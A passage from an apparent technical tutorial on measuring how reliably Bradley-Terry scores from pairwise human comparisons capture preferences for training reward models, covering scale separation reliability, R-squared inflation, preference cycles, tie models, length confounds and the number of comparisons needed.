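
SSR = (S² − MSE) / S²

In the three-response example, the variance of the scores is 0.84 and the average squared standard error is 0.15, so SSR is about 0.82. Three responses are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation is the same for larger sets.

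This formula assumes unpenalized scores, whose errors add to the true variance. A ridge penalty shrinks the scores, so their variance is smaller than the true variance. If the prior has the right spread, the correct formula is S² / (S² + MSE), where MSE is the average squared uncertainty with the penalty included. If the fitted scores have a variance of 0.64 and an uncertainty of 0.6 logits, roughly as in the running case, this formula gives 0.64. The usual formula would give 0.44, which is too low.

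### How biased the estimates are

SSR is generally higher than the split-half correlation. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, recalculated both for 101 data sets, mostly from education. The median was 0.91 for SSR and 0.79 for uncorrected split-half correlations. SSR was above 0.7, the usual minimum, in 96 data sets, but the split-half correlation was in only 68.

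Part of this gap arises because each half has less data. To make the comparison fairer, Kinnear and colleagues calculated SSR from one half of the annotators and compared it with the correlation between the halves, using only the 64 data sets without adaptive pair selection. When SSR was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 cases. They recommend a minimum SSR of 0.8 instead of 0.7 because, above 0.8, a similar number of new judgments would probably give scores that correlate above 0.7 with the current ones.

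The higher threshold is sensible, but it doesn't replace a split by annotator. One data set with nine novice judges had an SSR of 0.76 but a split-half correlation of only 0.26, or about 0.41 after the Spearman-Brown correction. The standard errors in SSR are calculated as if everyone judges by the same underlying scores. If a few people have strong and lasting preferences of their own, their repeated choices look like precise evidence about the responses. Because people often disagree about language model responses, it is better to report the corrected split-half figure when there are enough annotators, with SSR as a useful supplement.

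Earlier evidence for treating the two measures as equivalent is weaker than it sounds. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) studied 27 data sets in *Scale Separation Reliability* and concluded that SSR was "a quite good estimate of the split-half correlation". But their limits for the difference between the two ran from about −0.1 to 0.4, and an error of 0.4 would be enough to confuse poor scores with excellent ones. They also compared the SSR of each half with that half's squared correlation with the complete data, which they used as a stand-in for the truth. The results were mixed, and they are hard to interpret because each half is part of the complete data.

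Crompvoets and colleagues simulated the comparisons, so they could check SSR against the real score R-squared. They used 20 to 100 items, five variances for the true scores from 0 to 3, and random pairs after an initial round that linked all the items. They repeated each combination 100 times. When the true scores varied, SSR was usually close to the real value after a few comparisons per item, and almost always by 30 comparisons per item. It tended to be too high early on when there were 20 items and the true variance was 0.5.

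Crompvoets and colleagues worried mainly about individual data sets, since an estimate that is right on average can still be too high in a particular sample. They recommend at least 41 comparisons per item, which in their hardest condition kept the lower end of SSR's 95% range within 0.10 of the real value. They suggest 72 to keep it within 0.05. These numbers are for measuring reliability accurately, and the scores themselves may be good enough with fewer comparisons. They also advise using SSR only if the true variance is at least 1, which corresponds to a spread of 1 logit. The running case is at that limit and has only 10 comparisons per response, so its SSR would be a rough guide.

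### Correcting for noisy reference scores

Reliability also limits how well a reward model can appear to match scores derived from human judgments. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) gives the standard relationship for two noisy measurements: the observed correlation is the true correlation times the square root of the product of their reliabilities. After squaring,

observed R-squared = true R-squared × reliability of one × reliability of the other

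A reward model that always gives the same text the same score has no random error of this kind, so its reliability is 1. If the human scores have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect reward model would reach a score R-squared of only about 0.6 against them. An observed value of 0.45 would then correspond to about 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 against the true scores. Errors in the reliability estimate carry over to this corrected value, so if SSR is too high, the corrected value is too low.

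Retraining can change a network's predictions, which adds a second source of noise. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how authentic people find images, compared the predictions of ten variants of each model and used their average correlation as the model's reliability. It then estimated the highest observable correlation with human ratings as the square root of the product of human and model reliability. High agreement between retrained networks doesn't show that they are right, because two reward models could agree almost perfectly if both gave higher scores to longer responses.

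### How R-squared gets inflated

The values of 0.39 and 0.31 in the three-response example come from the same answers used to fit the scores, which inflates them. The inflation is modest there, with only two free gaps and 30 answers, but it can be severe in larger, sparser sets. If all the responses were equally good, a plain fit would still appear to explain about 2/k of the variance in its own answers, where k is the number of comparisons per response. That is about 20% when k = 10, all from fitting noise. On held-out comparisons, the same scores would do worse than predicting 50% every time. Label and win-rate R-squared should therefore be computed on held-out data, as McFadden's R-squared was in *Random Exploration is Random*.

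Adaptive pair selection, which uses earlier answers to choose the next pair, inflates SSR. Among the data sets that Kinnear and colleagues collected, the 19 with adaptive selection had an average SSR of 0.92, while the 32 non-adaptive ones with a similar range of comparisons per item averaged 0.85. These studies also differed in other ways, so adaptive selection may not explain the whole difference, but earlier simulations had already shown that it inflates SSR. If chance pushes one response up and another down in the first few comparisons, an algorithm that pairs responses with similar scores may never compare them directly. The gap between their scores then persists and raises SSR as a real difference would.

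A few extreme responses can also raise score R-squared. Suppose the true variance is 1 and a fit's error variance is 0.64, so score R-squared is 1/1.64 ≈ 0.61. If five of the 100 responses are replaced with gibberish that is 6 logits below the average of the others, the true variance rises to about 2.7. With the same error variance, score R-squared rises to about 0.81, though the fit ranks the other 95 responses no more accurately than before. Label R-squared would rise too, since almost everyone rejects gibberish. Recalculating each measure without the extreme responses shows how much they contribute.

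A single figure can hide differences in agreement along the scale, even without obvious outliers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared reward models' rankings of 7,350 items with human rankings. The rank correlation was 0.19 among the top 100 items and 0.08 among the bottom 100. A developer who uses the model to pick the best of several good responses should care most about agreement near the top.

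Pooling several prompts creates a different problem, because comparisons within a prompt don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found in *Poolwise* that 26% of the variance in helpfulness ratings in one data set lay between prompts. A model that predicted only each prompt's average could therefore reach a score R-squared of about 0.26 while doing no better than chance at choosing between responses to the same prompt. A model could also rank every prompt's responses correctly but have a low pooled R-squared because its constants were arbitrary.

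Their training experiment shows that this distinction matters. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. The version without this target was slightly more accurate within prompts, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when they used each version to select the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses selected using the version without the target had an average rating 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4. For data that compare responses only within prompts, score R-squared should be calculated after subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores.

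### Explaining rewards by features of the text

Some papers report an R-squared for a regression that predicts the reward from features of the text. This R-squared measures how much of the variation in reward those features account for, not how well the reward model predicts people's preferences. A reward model that counted words would have an R-squared of 1 in a regression on word count, even if people didn't care about length.

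*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports this kind of R-squared. A harmfulness score from an automatic judge explained 65% of the variance in reward in one training environment but only 5% in another. Simple surface features of the text explained a sizable part of the remaining variance.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, used such a regression to study what a reward model had learned from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model labeled each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted

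reward = prompt constant + Σ (coefficient × feature) + error

where each feature is 1 if the text has it and 0 otherwise. The constant absorbs differences between prompts. After training, a harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one with the same other features. For an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on these preferences, the coefficient was −0.85. The coefficient for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

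These coefficients are in the reward model's own units, so they can't be compared directly across models with different ranges of scores. They also depend on the language model's labels, which Revel and colleagues found could change with a different labeler. The regression also can't reliably separate the effects of overlapping features, so Revel and colleagues checked for overlap by computing R-squared when predicting each feature from all the others. They removed any feature with 1/(1 − R-squared) above 5, meaning that the other features explained more than 80% of its variance.

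The regression identified features that the model rewards, but the researchers needed the human choices to check whether those rewards were right. The trained model scored the preferred response higher in 74% of the pairs, up from 57% for the earlier version. Since those pairs came from the data set used for training, 74% may overstate the model's accuracy on new pairs.

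## Checking whether one score per response is enough

Scores can predict preferences poorly because people's answers are noisy, because there are too few comparisons, or because one score per response can't represent what people prefer. Collecting more comparisons fixes only the second problem, so it helps to find the cause before paying for more.

### Telling the causes apart

Repeated labels give the highest label R-squared that any model can reach if it sees only the two responses. In the variance form, this ceiling is 2A − 1, where A is how often two people agree on the same pair.

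To see the effect of more data, an analyst can fit the scores to half of the training comparisons, then three-quarters, then all of them, and test each fit on the same held-out comparisons.

| Main problem | Held-out fit compared with the ceiling | Effect of more comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy answers | Close to a low ceiling | Little change |
| Too few comparisons | Well below it | Rises toward it |
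| One score isn't enough | Well below it | Levels off below it |

In the running example, the held-out R-squared is about 0.16 and the ceiling is 0.27. If the fit kept improving toward 0.27 as comparisons were added, the problem would be too little data, whereas a fit that leveled off at 0.20 would suggest that one score per response misses some systematic part of the preferences. A neural reward model can also level off because the network is too limited to learn the right scores, so a clearer test is to fit a separate score to each response in a small set with many judgments.

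Estimating the ceiling takes many repeated labels. With 200 pairs each judged twice, its 95% interval would be about ±0.13, and narrowing that to ±0.05 would take about 1,400 pairs.

### A cycle

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. With ten comparisons per pair, every response wins 7 against one opponent and 3 against the other, or 10 out of 20. A Bradley-Terry fit chooses scores that make each response's expected wins equal its actual wins. Equal scores do this, so the fit predicts 50% for every pair.

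Always choosing the more popular response would be right 70% of the time, but the fitted scores do no better than guessing. Their log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.611 for the true probabilities. Two people would give the same answer 58% of the time, so the highest possible label R-squared is 0.16. The fitted scores' R-squared stays at zero however many comparisons people make.

Bradley-Terry log-odds add along a chain, so they must sum to zero around a loop. Here they sum to 3 × 0.85 ≈ 2.5. Preferences can also break this rule without forming a cycle. In the earlier variant, where A beat B and C 8 times each and B beat C 9 times, the log-odds of A over B and B over C add up to 3.6, but the log-odds of A over C are only 1.4.

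According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. Suppose A is the clearest response, C is the most accurate, and B is between them on both. Readers may overlook the small accuracy differences between A and B and between B and C, and choose the clearer response each time. But the accuracy difference between A and C is large enough to notice, so they choose C over A.

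A group can also produce a cycle when none of its members does. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. A single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences, so if every person has a consistent ranking, the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. In the example they are 70% each and add up to 210%, so differences between people couldn't fully explain the cycle.

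### Two groups with opposite tastes

Suppose half of the annotators score response A two logits above B and B two logits above C, while the other half have the opposite scores. Each person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the pooled win rate is 50% for every pair. Equal scores fit those rates perfectly, so no test of the pooled rates can detect that the two halves disagree.

Repeated labels help only if the same people answer twice, as in the earlier example of stable tastes. Asked twice to compare A with B, people would give the same answer about 79% of the time. A model given each annotator's group could predict 88% of the answers.

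When the groups differ in size, their disagreement causes a small error in the Bradley-Terry fit. With a 70/30 split, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 65% of the time and A beats C 69% of the time. The best fit predicts 62%, 62% and 73%. The 3-point error for A against B would reach two standard errors only after roughly 800 judgments of that pair, even though 30% of the annotators hold the reverse of the fitted order.

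Fitting one score per response can also rank a response first when most people prefer another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) relates Bradley-Terry fitting to the Borda rule, a voting method that ranks each option by its average win rate against the others. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fit puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B. B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but a developer who wants the majority's favorite would need another rule.

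### What the fit recovers

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what fitting does when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. They prove that, with unlimited data, the usual training loss equals a constant plus the average over compared pairs of

w log(w / P) + (1 − w) log((1 − w) / (1 − P))

where w is the true win rate and P is the predicted one. This expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two rates match and grows as they move apart. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence. In the 70% cycle, the closest model is still 0.082 away per comparison, which is the difference between the two log losses of 0.693 and 0.611.

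The average gives more weight to pairs that people compare more often. This affects which scores fit best if the model is wrong, but not if it is right. Suppose people judge A against B 20 times and the other two pairs in the cycle 10 times each, with the same 70% win rates. The fit now puts A 0.32 logits above B, and C halfway between them. Sampling pairs uniformly at random gives every pair the same expected weight, which makes the scores easier to interpret.

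An exact fit requires a positive strength for each response, with the ratio of strengths equal to the true odds for every compared pair. The odds around any loop must then multiply to 1. In the cycle they multiply to (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7, so no exact fit exists.

Pukdee and colleagues also show that the Bradley-Terry model fits exactly if each prompt's preferred and rejected responses come independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among preferred responses to its frequency among rejected ones. A response that makes up 6% of the preferred responses and 2% of the rejected ones would score log 3 ≈ 1.1. The condition can hold when a developer generates good and bad responses separately. It fails when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues treat strong violations of the condition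 as a warning that the model may be wrong.

That warning is easy to misapply to ordinary comparisons, because even if people judge random pairs exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the preferred and rejected responses are generally not independent. A response's chance of winning depends on its opponent. The theorem establishes only that some independent process would produce the same win probabilities. Checking loops of odds therefore tests the model more directly than checking independence.

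Their synthetic experiment shows how a misfit can go unnoticed. They used 16 items as both prompts and responses and generated true scores with a small neural network. One set of comparisons followed the Bradley-Terry model. For the other, they added up to 20 three-way cycles per prompt. Each cycle made one response more likely to beat a second, the second more likely to beat a third, and the third more likely to beat the first. This didn't change any response's expected number of wins, so the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores stayed the same. They then trained networks on samples of different sizes, with five random seeds each.

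| Training comparisons | Score error, no cycles | Score error, with cycles | Probability error, no cycles | Probability error, with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The score errors fell at similar rates in both settings, but the predicted probabilities remained much worse with cycles. The score error measures distance from the closest Bradley-Terry scores, so it can be small even when those scores describe the preferences poorly. Reliable scores can also describe them poorly, because two halves of a data set can produce nearly identical scores that both miss the same cycles. The researchers designed the cycles to leave the scores unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how common or large such errors are in human data.

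### Testing for misfit

Noise can create cycles even when one score per response is enough, so finding cycles doesn't show that it isn't. If every answer were a coin flip, a quarter of all triples with one answer per pair would form a cycle. With a spread of 1 logit, the Bradley-Terry model produces cycles in about 15% of these triples. In the running case, people would have compared all three pairs in only about 140 triples, and roughly 20 of these would be cycles by chance.

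Cycle rates are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which concerns long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges. Even the highest rate could come from noise alone if the answers were close enough in quality. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of language models' film preferences, improved on this by comparing the share of cycles with the shares expected from coin flips and from the fitted Bradley-Terry scores, keeping the same pairs and the same number of comparisons for each.

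Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, developed a formal test for models in which the win probability depends only on a score gap, including both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone's normal version. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) had covered only the Bradley-Terry case. The newer test works as follows:

1. Split the judgments of each pair into two halves.
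2. Fit the scores to the first half.
3. Use the second half to estimate the squared difference between each pair's true and predicted win rates, and add up these estimates.
4. Simulate data from models that satisfy the assumption, calculate the same total for each simulation, and take the 95th percentile as the threshold.
5. Reject the model if the total from the real data exceeds the threshold.

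Step 3 has to correct for noise, because squaring an observed win rate overstates the square of the true one on average. If a response won Z of k judgments, the test uses Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)) instead. This requires at least two judgments in the second half, so a pair with fewer than three in total contributes nothing, which rules out almost every pair in the running case.

Makur and Singh applied the test to human comparisons of language models from Chatbot Arena. They started with the 5 models that appeared most often and gradually expanded the set to 21, repeating the random split each time. The share of splits that exceeded the threshold rose from about 10% for small sets to about 60% with 21 models. They suggest that groups of around nine models give an accurate fit.

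The result is a reason to doubt that a single scale is enough for many models, but it doesn't show that people's preferences form cycles. The test treated "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons. A standard Bradley-Terry model predicts the same win rate for both, so position bias would also count as misfit. Adding models can also make the test more sensitive, so more rejections don't necessarily mean larger errors. The 60% comes from repeated splits of the same data, not independent tests. Each score belonged to a model, averaged over many prompts, so the result is only weak evidence about responses to a single prompt.

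### Modeling ties

Counting a tie as half a win for each response is enough for estimating scores, but it can't predict how often people will call a tie. Two classic extensions of the Bradley-Terry model can. With g as the score gap between A and B, Rao and Kupper's model gives

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − η)))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(g + η))

and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. The threshold η is the smallest difference a judge can notice on a given occasion. Davidson's model instead gives a win for A, a win for B and a tie the relative weights exp(g/2), exp(−g/2) and ν. If people call a tie 20% of the time when two responses are equally good, the models predict:

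| Score gap (logits) | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 18% |
| 2 | 9% | 14% |
| 3 | 4% | 10% |

In Davidson's model, comparisons with a winner still follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so its scores are easier to compare with those from an ordinary fit.

Both models assume that the chance of a tie depends only on the score gap, but two nearly identical refusals should tie more often than two very different poems of equal quality. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, let the tie threshold vary between pairs of language models. Giving each pair its own threshold would add thousands of parameters, so they built the thresholds from a smaller number of tie factors for each language model. They fitted this version to about 1.37 million Chatbot Arena comparisons of 129 models, of which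 20.4% were ties. The errors below are weighted root-mean-square errors in the number of ties per pair.

| Rao-Kupper version | Parameters | Error on fitted data | Error on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all pairs | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 1 tie factor per model | 258 | 99.2 | 74.3 |
| 10 tie factors per model | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 tie factors per model | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

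The held-out data came from a separate split, so only differences within a column are meaningful. Using ten factors halved the held-out error, but with twenty the model overfitted and lost almost all of that gain. With ten factors, the held-out error for wins fell from 54.5 to 26.3, but the error for losses rose from 29.1 to 38.6.

Ameli and colleagues tried 30 models and found that their rankings were all highly correlated, with the top chatbots keeping stable positions. Counting each tie as half a win is therefore adequate when only the order matters. If predicted tie rates matter, the running case has enough comparisons to fit a single tie parameter, but fitting ten factors for each of 100 responses would require more parameters than there are comparisons.

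### Response length

If people favor longer responses regardless of content, length becomes a confounder, because a high score may reflect better content or more words. Suppose each doubling of length adds 0.3 logits. A response four times as long as another of equal quality would score 0.6 logits higher and be preferred about 65% of the time. A single score per response can capture a preference for length, so the model can fit well and pass every test for cycles.

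An obvious remedy is to add a length term to the score gap:

g = s(A) − s(B) + β × (log length of A − log length of B)

With per-response scores, however, comparisons can't determine β. Each response has a fixed length, so any change in β can be canceled by changing the scores. A ridge penalty would produce an estimate of β, but how much of the preference is attributed to length rather than to the scores would depend on the penalty. Regressing the fitted scores on length only measures the association between them.

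The length term can work when each score belongs to a language model whose responses vary in length, as in Chatbot Arena. Even then, longer responses may win because they are more complete, and removing the whole effect of length would penalize useful detail. Having people compare versions of the same response with and without padding would provide stronger evidence.

### Annotator effects and separate scores

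When annotators differ mainly in how carefully they judge, an analyst can multiply the score gap by each annotator's reliability, γ. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) includes such models among its methods for combining crowdsourced judgments. An annotator's influence on the scores grows with γ, and is small when γ is near zero because the annotator answers almost at random. Sun and colleagues use the same kind of parameter to describe annotators ranging from random to perfect.

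Giving each person a reliability parameter adds only one parameter per person and still produces a single ranking. But the model assumes that everyone shares the same underlying order. Someone with unusual but consistent taste would look unreliable and lose influence, which is a serious drawback if the scores should represent the whole group. Estimates for people with few answers are also noisy. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a data set of mental healthcare decisions annotated by clinicians, used a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model with annotator-specific parameters. It combined each annotator's answers across questions to reduce overfitting while preserving differences between annotators.

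If tastes differ, separate scores for each group describe them better and show a developer which responses divide people. In the running example, however, each of two equal groups would have only about five comparisons per response, and someone would still have to decide which group's scores to use.

The groups may also be hard to find. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying hidden groups of annotators requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise preferences. Recording annotators' identities should help, because one person's answers to several overlapping pairs give much of the same information as a ranking.

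### General preference models

A general preference model gives each response several numbers instead of one and calculates a preference for each pair from those numbers. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) explains that the calculation is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the two responses only reverses the sign. In a simple version, A has coordinates (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds that A beats B are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 0.99, each beats the next with log-odds of 0.85, which reproduces the 70% cycle.

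In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024), a model of this kind predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, and far more accurately than a Bradley-Terry reward model with the same 2-billion-parameter base. The test pairs differed from the training pairs but came from the same data set, which the researchers had chosen to study cycles. The result is good evidence that the model can represent cycles, but weak evidence that it would predict ordinary preferences better on new prompts.

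The added flexibility also makes the output harder to use, because there may be no best response to select and no single reward for reinforcement learning. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes an alternative that treats training as a game between two players. In the 70% cycle, the solution is to produce A, B and C equally often, since any fixed choice would lose to one of the others.

With two coordinates per response, the running example would have 200 parameters and only 500 answers to fit them to. A penalty could keep the fit stable, but an analyst should see a clear improvement in held-out log loss before giving up the single ranking that one score per response provides.

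## How many comparisons a given number of responses needs

The 500 comparisons in the running case are more than enough to include all 100 responses and enough for moderately accurate scores, but far too few to find the exact top ten. The number of comparisons needed also grows differently for these goals as the number of responses, n, increases.

| Goal | Comparisons needed | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
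|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every pair once | n(n − 1)/2 | 4,950 | 499,500 | 49,995,000 |
| Include nearly every response, with independent random pairs | (n/2) ln n | 230 | 3,454 | 46,052 |
| Reach a score R-squared of 0.9, with a spread of 1 logit | About 25n | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Find the exact top K, with a fixed gap at the cutoff | Proportional to n ln n | Baseline | 15 times the baseline | 200 times the baseline |

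The last row shows only the rate of growth, because the theory behind it leaves a constant unspecified.

Judging every pair is practical for small sets, since ten responses have only 45 pairs. In larger sets, judging every pair adds precision that few analysts need, because each response appears in 99 comparisons if there are 100 responses and in 999 if there are 1,000.

### Including every response

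With m independent random comparisons among n responses, each response appears 2m/n times on average, and its chance of never appearing is about exp(−2m/n). The expected number of missing responses is therefore about n × exp(−2m/n), which falls to one when m = (n/2) ln n. For 100 responses, that is about 230 comparisons, with each response appearing in 4.6 of them on average.

At this threshold, the chance that every response is included is still only about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 380 comparisons for 100 responses and 61,000 for 10,000. The logarithm appears because random draws often repeat responses that people have already judged. A balanced draw avoids these repeats and includes all 100 responses in 50 comparisons.

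To put all the responses on one scale, the comparison graph also has to be connected, which takes at least n − 1 comparisons. The simulations in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* connected it with n comparisons by comparing each item with the next and the last with the first. With random pairs, the graph usually becomes connected once every response has been in at least one comparison, so the threshold for connecting the graph is the same as for including every response. Chen and colleagues note that a large random comparison graph is almost certainly disconnected if the average number of opponents per item is clearly below ln n.

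In the running example, independent draws would leave out any response in fewer than one in 200 data sets, so including every response is not the difficulty.

### Reaching a given score R-squared

The number of comparisons needed for accurate scores overall grows in proportion to the number of responses. To see why, suppose we know the scores of a response's opponents. If p is the response's chance of winning a comparison, and w is the average of p(1 − p) over random pairs, then its number of wins after k comparisons has a variance of about kw.

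Raising the response's score by a small amount x raises its expected wins by about kwx, so one lucky win raises the fitted score by about 1/(kw). If the opponents are as good as the response and k = 10, then kw = 2.5 and one lucky win adds about 0.4 logits. The number of wins has variance kw, so the error in the fitted score has variance kw/(kw)² = 1/(kw).

The true scores have a variance of s², where s is the spread. If the errors are independent of the true scores, then

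score R-squared ≈ s² / (s² + 1/(kw))

Solving for k gives the number of comparisons per response for a target R-squared, written R²:

k ≈ R² / ((1 − R²) × w × s²)

Neither formula contains n, so the number of comparisons per response needed to reach a given R-squared doesn't depend on the number of responses. The total number of comparisons, nk/2, is therefore proportional to n. The values of w below come from averaging numerically over random pairs with normally distributed scores.

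| Spread (logits) | w | R-squared at k = 10 | k for 0.8 | k for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 71 | 160 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 22 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 12 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 8 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 5 | 12 |

A wider spread lowers w, because each comparison is less informative about the exact gap. But it also makes the true differences larger relative to the errors, and this effect is stronger. Responses from a single good model may have a narrow spread and so need several times as many comparisons as responses from a mix of strong and weak models.

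For the running case, the formula gives an R-squared of about 0.65 with 500 comparisons, 0.78 with 1,000, 0.90 with 2,500 and 0.95 with 5,000. The same gain in R-squared takes more comparisons as R-squared rises.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula slightly underestimates the error variance because the opponents' scores aren't known exactly. In the running case it gives 0.55, but the standard error of about 0.8 logits calculated earlier corresponds to 0.64, which lowers R-squared to about 0.61. The difference shrinks as k increases, but the single-digit values of k in the table are too low to be reliable.

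Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, support the approximation by proving that, in large sets, the maximum-likelihood error in each score is close to the response's excess wins divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over its comparisons. They also prove that maximum likelihood achieves the lowest average squared error that any method can guarantee in such sets, and that Rank Centrality does not.

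Their proof requires a limited range of scores and an average number of opponents well above (ln n)^1.5. For 100 responses that threshold is 9.9, so the running case, with about ten opponents per response, doesn't meet the second condition. Plain maximum likelihood would also give infinite scores in this case, so the formula is at best a guide to how well a penalized fit will do.

The formula describes the set as a whole, but the best responses have larger errors than average. A response 2.5 logits above the mean wins most of its comparisons, so its average p(1 − p) is about 0.085, compared with 0.21 for a response at the mean. After ten comparisons, the standard error would be about 1.1 logits for the stronger response and 0.7 for the one at the mean. Random pairs therefore give the least precise estimates for the top responses, which is a problem for a developer looking for the best one.

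The formula also assumes independent answers, so it is too optimistic if annotators have lasting differences in taste or if the pairs come from rankings.

*Parameter Estimation for Generalized Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2016) derives upper and lower bounds on the average squared error. For random pairs and nearly equal scores, the lower bound for any unbiased method is about 2n/m, where m is the total number of comparisons. The simple formula 1/(kw) gives the same value when w = 0.25. A ridge penalty introduces bias, so its error can be somewhat below this bound.

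Their upper bound guarantees a given error with a number of comparisons proportional to n(ln n + 2). The constant is enormous if the scores vary much. For 100 responses with scores between −2.5 and 2.5, guaranteeing an error variance of 0.64 would take about 92 million comparisons, though the running case should reach that error with about 500. The bound shows how the required number of comparisons grows, but it is too loose for deciding how many to collect. Chen and colleagues later removed the logarithm from the guarantee on average error for Rank Centrality.

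Vojnovic and Yun also consider asking people to pick the best of several responses. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to such choices, when scores are nearly equal, having people choose from three responses instead of two reduces the lower bound on the error by a quarter. Showing them more responses never reduces it by more than half. Choosing from three requires reading 50% more text, so for the same amount of reading, the bound is slightly lower with pairs.

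### Finding the exact top K

A developer may instead want to identify exactly the K best responses. Scores that are accurate overall don't guarantee this, because placing even one response on the wrong side of the cutoff makes the set wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that both penalized maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality find the exact top K with high probability if the total number of comparisons is at least

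c × n ln n / Δ²

where c is an unspecified constant and Δ is the gap at the cutoff. They measure the gap in strengths, the exponentials of the scores:

Δ = (strength of response K − strength of response K + 1) / highest strength

The same gap in logits can therefore give very different values of Δ. Suppose the best response scores 2. If the runner-up scores 1.8, Δ for finding the top response is 0.18. For a cutoff between scores of 1.0 and 0.8, Δ is only 0.07. Halving Δ quadruples the number of comparisons, because the formula contains the square of Δ.

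The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The answers are independent and follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- Each pair enters the comparison graph at random, with the same probability, regardless of earlier answers.
- The average number of opponents per response is at least a sufficiently large constant times ln n.
- The range of scores stays fixed as n grows.
- The number of judgments per pair grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

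Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, had already proved a matching lower bound. For any probability p below one half, if the number of comparisons is below a smaller constant times n ln n / Δ², every method fails with probability at least p on some set of scores with gap Δ. Together, the two results settle how the required number of comparisons grows in the worst case, though a particular set of scores may need fewer.

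The logarithm comes from the largest error, which tends to grow with the number of responses. With 100 independent, normally distributed errors, the largest overestimate is typically about 2.5 standard errors. With 1,000 it is about 3.2, and with 10,000 about 3.9. A mediocre response with a large overestimate can push a better one out of the top K. To keep the largest error below half the gap, the number of comparisons per response has to grow roughly in proportion to ln n. The average error doesn't grow this way, so reaching a fixed R-squared doesn't require the logarithmic increase. A balanced draw ensures that every response appears, but large errors can still occur.

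In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 200 items, the errors hardly changed when they compared more pairs but judged each pair fewer times, keeping the total number of judgments the same. This supports using comparisons per response as the main measure, at least for the narrow range of scores they used, about 0.7 logits. To test how well the methods found the top ten items, they used about 1,000 comparisons per item, a hundred times as many as in the running case.

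The guarantees are much weaker when scores vary widely. For penalized maximum likelihood, the general theorem multiplies the required number of comparisons by the fourth power of the ratio between the highest and lowest strengths. In the running case that ratio is about 150, and the theorem's condition on the share of compared pairs would be impossible to meet. Chen and colleagues leave open how many comparisons are truly required when the range is wide.

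Among 100 normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the best is typically 0.36 logits above the second best, and the tenth is only 0.057 above the eleventh. Two neighboring responses will be put in the right order about 98% of the time if the standard error of their difference is half the gap between their scores. With random pairs, that takes roughly 33,000 comparisons for the top two and 770,000 for the tenth and eleventh. Comparing closely scored responses more often would reduce these numbers, but the pairs would no longer be random.

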